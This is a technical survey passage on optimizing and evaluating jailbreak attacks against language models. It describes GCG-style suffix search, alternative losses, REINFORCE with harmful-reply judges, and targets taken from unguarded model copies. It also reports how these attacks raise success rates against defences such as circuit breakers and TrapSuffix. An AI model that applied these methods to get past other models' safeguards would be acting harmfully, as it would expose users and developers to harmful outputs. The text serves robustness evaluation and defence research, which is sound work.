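A target string specifies one token at each position, though several may work equally well. Thompson and Sklar's *FLRT* (2024) keeps a clamped target-string loss for the first few tokens. At each later position, the loss measures how far the attacked model's whole next-token distribution is from that of a teacher, a less guarded model. The teacher is given the request without the attack text that surrounds it in the attacked model's prompt. A variant compares internal activations instead. The objective also rewards fluent attack text and penalizes repetition.

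A teacher gives the search information about the body of the reply, which a target opening doesn't. Zhu and colleagues see two difficulties with using a teacher. There may be no prompt that makes the attacked model imitate it, in which case the loss can't fall very far. And if the teacher's replies vary a lot, the attack may need many of them to represent the teacher's behaviour.

Other objectives add a term for the attacked model's internal states. One penalizes activations along a "refusal direction", a pattern that researchers associate with refusing. Another rewards high attention to the suffix just before the model begins its reply. These terms can provide a gradient before the reply changes, but they are less directly tied to the reply that the judge will score. If a model can refuse without the measured pattern, an attack can suppress the pattern and still fail.

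### Penalizing a refusal after the opening

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, keep the target string but add a penalty for what comes after it. Their loss has two stages. At first, the attack minimizes

$$-\log p(T \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, T),$$

where $r$ is a refusal that they collected from the same model. This makes the opening more likely and a refusal straight after it less likely. The attack works through several collected refusals in turn. Once the model's reply begins with something close to the target, the loss changes to penalize the harmless continuation that the model has just written. If refusals keep coming back, the attack returns to the first stage.

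The penalty specifies what to avoid but not what a successful answer would look like. It also has no lower limit, so the attack can keep reducing the loss by making one particular disclaimer less and less likely, even if the model words its disclaimer differently.

Xu and colleagues report success rates of 100% on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, compared with 98%, 54% and 92% for GCG. But the strongest baseline, an earlier method called I-GCG that changes the target wording and the search, also reached 100% on all three. Xu and colleagues' full method also ranks token swaps differently from GCG, so the comparison with GCG doesn't isolate the effect of the two-stage loss.

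### Scoring sampled replies with REINFORCE

Geisler and colleagues go back to the probability of a harmful reply. They maximize the expected reward, where the reward is a judge's estimate that the reply is harmful. Their gradient comes from REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only sampled replies, their rewards and their log-probabilities. For $K$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, it is roughly

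$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x),$$

where $b_i$ is the mean reward of the other replies. Suppose the judge gives one of four replies a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The harmful reply gets a weight of 1, and each harmless one gets −1/3. The attack then makes the harmful reply more likely and the other three less likely. If all four rewards were 0, every weight would be zero, so Geisler and colleagues adjust the baseline slightly to keep pushing away from harmless replies.

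At the start of an attack, replies sampled from a well-guarded model are nearly always harmless. The attack therefore uses up to four chosen replies: the usual target string with a continuation, a random reply, the greedy reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the attack also scores shorter pieces of each reply to get intermediate feedback.

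The next table compares success rates on 200 requests. PGD here is a text version that optimizes mixtures of tokens and then converts them back to single tokens.

| Model | GCG, target string | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target string | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
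| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

In the GCG tests, the same judge guided the attack and scored the results. With PGD, the search and the scoring used different judges, and the attack still gained 5 to 30 points, so the improvement doesn't come only from optimizing for the scoring judge.

An experiment on Llama 3 helps explain the gain. The target string alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random reply gave 36%, and lengthening the target as well gave 34%. Adding the best harmful reply found so far raised the rate to 56%, and including the greedy reply raised it to 73%. Sampling alone was therefore not enough. Much of the gain came from letting the attack aim for a harmful reply the model had already produced, so the method is partly a way of finding better target strings during the run.

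GCG uses its loss both to propose token swaps and to choose among the resulting candidates. Geisler and colleagues also tested these uses separately, keeping the target-string gradient to propose swaps but choosing among the candidates with the REINFORCE objective. The attack still worked well. Even random swaps with this selection rule beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. On this model, how the attack ranked candidates mattered more than which gradient it used to propose them.

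In one closely examined run, a randomly sampled reply was harmful by step 7 and the greedy reply by step 17. The cross-entropy of the original target fell at first, then rose after the greedy reply became harmful. In an attack that optimized only for the target string, that rise would have registered as lost progress. Some successful replies began with a refusal and gave the harmful answer later.

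Generating and judging replies makes each iteration take longer. Geisler and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks by running time and ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 iterations. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks were ahead at most time budgets.

### TROPT: changing the loss or the target

These gains come from different models, requests, judges and search methods, so their sizes aren't comparable. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested several of the ideas under the same conditions. They attacked Gemma-3-12B with MAC, a version of GCG with momentum, and changed one part of the attack at a time. They ran each variant 45 times, using 15 requests and three random seeds. They then added every finished suffix to 100 other harmful requests and averaged the judge's scores.

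| Change | Median compared with the basic attack |
|---|---|
| Token-level margin loss | Slightly lower |
| Clamped cross-entropy | Lower |
| Extra term for attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra term against the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
| Target string from an unguarded copy of the model | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Next-token distributions from an unguarded copy | More than 1.5 times as high |

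The unguarded copy was Gemma-3 with its refusal direction removed. Its replies supplied a 20-token target for each request. The basic attack already used varied affirmative targets, written by Claude Opus 4.6, but they weren't in the attacked model's own style. (Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested changes to the starting text and the prompt layout, which have separate effects.)

Changing the loss brought no consistent gain, while changing the target did. This agrees with the AdvPrefix results, although Zhu and colleagues scored each attack on the request it was built for, and Ben-Tov and Sharif scored suffixes on new requests. A loss that improved success only on the original request could therefore show no gain in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test. Their margin-loss result also applies to one particular version, with a required lead of 5 and five times the weight on the first token. In the three-token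 example, that version would still favour suffix A.

The attack in the next-token distributions row replaces both the loss and the target, so it doesn't belong clearly to either category. It did about as well as targeting the copy's plain text, so most of its gain could come from the text rather than from comparing distributions.

The effect of the loss also depends on the task. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized one suffix for ten requests at once, clamped cross-entropy and the attention term both reached about 1.5 times the basic median, while targets from the unguarded copy reached about 2.9 times. The clamp plausibly helps because ordinary cross-entropy can keep falling on requests the suffix already handles, while the clamp leaves more weight on the others.

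They also didn't test the two-stage loss or REINFORCE. Their results are good evidence for trying a better target first when an attack uses cross-entropy, but they don't show that all losses are equivalent. Scoring the reply itself changes the objective much more than replacing cross-entropy with a margin at the same target tokens.

Target-string loss, the usual objective, can be a reasonable guide to which search method works better, even when it is a poor estimate of how robust the model is. Across 14 search methods on four models, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that methods with lower target-string losses also tended to have higher success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

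### Defences that resist one objective

If most evaluations use the same kind of opening, a developer can raise measured robustness by training the model never to write it, or to stop complying after writing it. Suppose training cuts the probability of the usual opening from 50% to 0.1% but leaves another harmful opening at 30%. An attack that targets the usual opening now starts from a much higher loss and may fail every time, although the model remains easy to attack through the other opening. Zhu and colleagues suspect that newer models had some of this training, and their results with selected targets suggest that it didn't generalize well.

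The clearest example is a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful replies. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, GCG with the usual target succeeded on 2% of requests. The success rate rose to 14% with AdvPrefix targets and the same cross-entropy loss, and to 23% with REINFORCE starting from the usual target. If only the 2% result had been reported, the defence would seem to stop nearly every attack.

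REINFORCE reached 50% when it started from better replies, taken from successful attacks on the undefended model. That figure covers only requests on which those earlier attacks had succeeded, so the gap between 2% and 50% overstates the effect of the objective. The defended model's replies also often broke down into repetition toward the end. Even so, the 23% result on the full set is more than ten times the original 2%.

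An evaluator can try several objectives on each request and count the request as resisted only if all of them fail, as is done with attacks on images. If a defence targets the usual loss, at least one objective should use a different opening or score the reply directly.

TrapSuffix, by Du and colleagues, explicitly targets that loss. They fine-tune a model so that suffixes containing certain rare "trap" tokens have a slightly lower target-string loss than their neighbours, while further training keeps those suffixes from producing harmful answers. Another term changes the gradient to make an attack more likely to select trap tokens as swaps. The search is meant to either get stuck at a harmless suffix or succeed with one that the defender can recognize.

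Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models and report that the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. (Their abstract says "below 0.01%", but the 0.01 in their results is a fraction.) They count a harmful reply as a successful defence if the suffix contains a trap token. Their figures list 124 harmful replies, 109 of which had a trap token in the suffix. If these counts cover all 1,500 attempts, the model gave a harmful reply about 8% of the time. The reply is just as harmful when the suffix is recognized, though recognizing it may be useful to a company that monitors its service.

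Attackers who knew about the defence and avoided some or all of the trap tokens still had no success with GCG on 25 requests to Qwen-2.5-7B. GCG's success rate on the undefended model was 28%, so about seven successes in 25 would have been typical without the defence. Zero in 25 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. In a further test, the attacker ran up to 4,000 iterations.

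Both tests used GCG, and the defence reshapes GCG's usual loss. The tests give some evidence that avoiding the traps isn't enough to make the search succeed. They don't show how the model would fare against a target string in its own style or an attack that scores whole replies, which are the changes that revealed the circuit-breaker model's weakness.

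## Search budget, starting text and success counting for language models

In GCG's original settings, which Ben-Tov and Sharif also used, the suffix has 20 tokens and each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target-string loss with respect to the embedding of each suffix token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.
2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there, and shortlist the best 256.
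3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each changing a single token.
4. Run the model on the 512 resulting suffixes and continue from the one with the lowest loss.

If $g$ is the gradient at one position, $e$ the current token's embedding and $e_v$ a candidate's, the estimate in step 2 is

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_v - e).$$

This assumes the loss changes linearly between two embeddings that may be far apart, so it is only accurate enough to make a shortlist. Step 4 measures the actual loss.

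### Why a token swap has no step size

In PGD, the gradient sets the direction of each step and α sets its length, so an evaluator can shorten a step without changing its direction. A token attack can only move between the fixed embeddings of the vocabulary, so the choice of token sets both the direction and the length of the step, and there is usually no token halfway along it.

Xu and colleagues point out that GCG's estimate of how a token swap changes the loss mixes the direction the embedding moves with the distance it moves. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the loss falls as the first number rises. A swap that moves the embedding by (2, 0) has an estimated change of −2. A swap that moves it by (3, 4) has an estimated change of −3 and ranks higher, although it mostly changes the second number. It also moves the embedding 2.5 times as far, and the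 estimate is less reliable over longer distances.

The closest thing to a step size is the number of tokens an attack changes at once. The GASLITE attack makes seven swaps per iteration. One random-search attack starts by changing blocks of four neighbouring tokens and shrinks the blocks during the run, much as a decaying schedule shortens PGD's steps.

### Fourteen search methods with the same compute

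Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They ran each method on each model with 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, for 180 runs per method. Every run minimized the same target-string loss and was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run uses. For each combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

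| Method | Difference from GCG | Swaps tested per iteration | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Draws candidate swaps slightly differently | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Adds momentum to the gradient | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | – | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | 32 | about 5 |

Two mean ranks differ significantly if they are at least 1.48 apart. By this standard, PAL only just beats GCG, and MAC does not beat it. The test treats the 180 runs as independent, though they involve only 15 requests, so the real threshold is probably higher.

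GCG and RAL are statistically tied, which shows that a well-tuned search without gradients can match a standard one that uses them. However, RAL tests far fewer swaps per iteration than GCG, so it can complete many more iterations with the same compute. PAL is a better comparison for RAL because the two share most of their design, and PAL leads by about two ranks, which suggests that gradients do help this search.

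A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a combination of PAL and MAC, it came first with a mean rank of 3.26, within the margin of error, and PAL's mean rank worsened from about 3 to 3.49.

The rank correlation of 0.90 between loss reached and judged success was calculated from each method's averages, not from results on individual requests. Some of the 14 methods were very weak, such as HotFlip, which came last by a wide margin. Including weak methods makes a high correlation easier to get, so the 0.90 is weaker evidence about the order of the top four.

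### Iteration caps and unequal budgets

A cap on iterations would have favoured GCG, which tests 16 times as many swaps per iteration as RAL. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the compute per step on Llama 3.1 8B. One step of GCG used the same compute as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens, and one step of GCG with the REINFORCE objective used the same compute as sampling 392. At the same number of iterations, the REINFORCE version therefore gets about four times the compute.

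Running time is a poor measure of search budget because it depends on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif's implementation of GCG took about 60 minutes on average to complete 500 steps, while nanoGCG, a popular older implementation, took about 149 minutes with identical settings. The two reached nearly the same mean loss, 0.60 and 0.63.

Even when all methods get equal compute, the size of the budget affects their ranking. With a third of the full cap, the order of the 14 methods was almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.98), but with a thirtieth, the correlation was only 0.58. Methods based on beam search, which build the suffix token by token, did relatively well on small budgets. They stop once the suffix is complete, in some cases after less than a tenth of the full cap, and can't use the remaining compute without a restart.

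As with images, a cap that ends the search too early overstates robustness, especially for models on which the search progresses slowly. A cap can also reverse which of two attacks appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, using five separate searches and up to 25 replies per request. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with a single reply. When both attacks could use at most five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

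Rewriting also went from five searches to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal. Compute was still unequal after the change, because rewriting uses extra model calls to revise and check its prompts.

### Starting text and random seeds

The 14-method comparison started every suffix from random tokens. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested individual changes to MAC on Gemma-3-12B, they also tried starting from a handwritten instruction to begin the reply affirmatively. This gave a median score on new requests more than twice that of random starts, but scores varied much more from run to run.

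A handwritten prompt layout from earlier work scored higher still, above 60% with every suffix. Optimization contributed very little to these scores. The layout scored 72% with twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimized suffix, while the exclamation marks alone scored 2%. Optimizing the suffix for one request raised the layout's mean score by at most about six points.

Beyer and colleagues found something similar with AutoDAN, a genetic search that begins with handwritten prompts. On two of their four models, the starting prompts already worked so well that the search could add little. Evaluators should therefore report how often the starting text succeeds before any search. Otherwise, readers could credit the search with a 75% success rate that is mostly due to the starting text.

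The random seed determines the starting tokens and which swaps the attack samples, so running another seed is effectively a restart. Suppose two attacks are each run with three seeds on 100 requests, and each seed succeeds on 30. The first attack succeeds on the same 30 requests every time, while the second succeeds on a different 30 with no overlap. Both average 30% per seed, but if a request counts as broken when any seed succeeds, the first attack scores 30% and the second 90%.

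Reporting each seed's result for each request shows which case applies. It also prevents an unfair comparison between the best seed of a new attack and a single run of an old one. Such a comparison would particularly favour a starting text with variable results. Ben-Tov and Sharif's published spread doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because it combines three seeds with 15 requests.

### One greedy reply, one sample or the best of many

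Even after the search is finished, the same suffix can produce different replies depending on how the model's output is decoded. For example, 2% of sampled replies might be harmful while the greedy reply is harmless.

| Measurement | Result for this request |
|---|---|
| Greedy reply | Always a failure |
| One sampled reply | Success 2% of the time |
| Any success in 50 sampled replies | Success 64% of the time |

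If each sample has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent samples succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This is the same formula as for restarts. The single-sample rate estimates the risk to a user who asks once, while the best-of-50 rate measures how often a persistent attacker can succeed, or what a company should expect when many people send the same prompt.

Published attacks differ widely in how many replies are judged. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG is usually evaluated on one reply after 500 steps. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, is evaluated on up to 90 replies. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of the request, is evaluated on up to 10,000.

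Beyer and colleagues sampled replies to prompts from five attacks on four models, using 100 requests. Greedy replies succeeded 16.4% of the time and single sampled replies 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sampling 50 replies had a much larger effect, as these results for GCG show.

| Model | One sampled reply | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
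| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after an affirmative opening | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request, but less robust with 50. This is because Gemma gives harmful replies less often on average, but gives them to more of the requests.

Sampling also takes little compute compared with searching. In these tests, GCG's 250 steps used about as much compute as generating 23,000 replies. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave a reply the judge accepted as harmful on 12% of requests when sampled once and on 61% when sampled 1,000 times. Those 1,000 samples use about as much compute as 11 GCG steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the unaltered requests with the same number of replies as the attack. Without that baseline, an evaluator can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from the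 altered prompt and how much from asking repeatedly.

An evaluator who has stored $M$ replies to a request, of which $k$ are harmful, can calculate the success rate for any smaller number $n$ without new samples. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses the chance that a random subset contains at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}.$$

With 2 harmful replies among 100, this gives 75% for $n = 50$. The figure describes repeated attempts only if the attempts differ. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, all 100 replies would be identical. As a check, the paper suggests dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. This ratio is between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests.

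### Predicting success at larger budgets

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits the success rate after $N$ attempts with a power law,

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b},$$

and uses it to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. With $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, for example, success would rise from 5% after one attempt to 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000.

As with restarts, progress slows because the remaining requests are the hardest. The forecast therefore depends on the requests that a small sample provides the least information about. The formula also approaches 100% for any positive $b$, so it cannot account for requests that the model never answers harmfully.

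*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. It also counts altered prompts separately from the replies to each one. One reply to each of 100 prompts and 100 replies to one prompt are both 100 attempts, but their success rates may differ.

### False successes after many attempts

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-f)^N$.

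| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 12% | 12% | 72% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful reply would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. The success rate measured with such a judge is therefore no longer a lower bound on how often the model can be made to fail.

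A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for some judges. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares its judge with human labels on 300 conversations and estimates a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15%. It estimates that these errors change the measured success rate by about 2.5 points, but that is possible only when the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. If the true success rate were 10%, the measured rate would be about 19%, even if the judge gave only one verdict per request.

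The table assumes that judge errors are independent, which is too pessimistic for plain refusals because judges seldom misclassify them. Errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of reply. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that scored the content counted 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

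The same paper shows the effect of repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B, using 50 unaltered requests. With one reply per request, three automated judges found no successes. With 100 replies per request, the phrase-matching judge found a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% and the language model judge on 50%. One researcher, reading the replies informally, found successes on about 42%. Much of the increase therefore seems to be real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

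### How much to correct for the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judge errors can change which attack looks best. The study collected 6,642 human labels for replies from five attacks on four models. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. It had the lowest when the study multiplied each attack's rate by the share of judge-accepted replies that people also considered harmful.

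The study's main finding is that judges do little better than chance, but people labelled only replies that one judge had already classified as harmful, which left out nearly all the easy refusals. The near-chance accuracy of the other judges therefore applies to difficult cases. The overall share of false positives is also unclear, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful replies out of 6,642 but gives that share as 78% instead of 22%.

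Multiplying the success rate by the share of accepted replies that are truly harmful lowers it too much when a request has several accepted replies, since only one of them has to be harmful. Beyer and colleagues accounted for this after two people checked 400 accepted replies. Their correction lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one reply per request, but only from 65% to 62% with 50. They report that 59% of accepted greedy replies were truly harmful, while their corrected rates imply about 79%. Their calculation may still overstate the success rate, because a judge that wrongly accepts one reply to a request may also wrongly accept similar replies.

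Judge errors are also a reason not to stop an attack at the first accepted reply. If the judge wrongly accepts the tenth reply when the fortieth would have been harmful, the attack stops too early, and a human who later checks the tenth reply would wrongly count the request as resisted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies per request.

### Second judges and human checks

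If two judges each have a false-positive rate of 1% and make independent errors, requiring both to agree reduces the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts from 63% to 1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance falls only to 39%.

Different judges can make the same mistakes. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a reply from Claude 2.1 that listed numbered steps with unfilled placeholders instead of instructions. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it 10 out of 10, and a rule-based judge also accepted it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had misclassified.

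A second judge is most useful when it differs from the one that guided the attack, because a search can exploit the errors of the judge guiding it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using different judges, although in their own tests the same model both guided and scored some attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false-positive rates separately from accuracy because false positives directly inflate measured success. In its human-labeled data, partial successes are labeled as successes. Evaluators also need to state how they count partial successes.

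Checking a judge on a labelled sample in advance isn't enough for large budgets. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the judge to classify about 5,800 harmless replies without a mistake, or nearly 600,000 for 10,000 attempts. Having people read the accepted replies for each request until they find a truly harmful one takes far less work. For 100 requests with five accepted replies each, they would read at most 500 replies, however many the attack generated.
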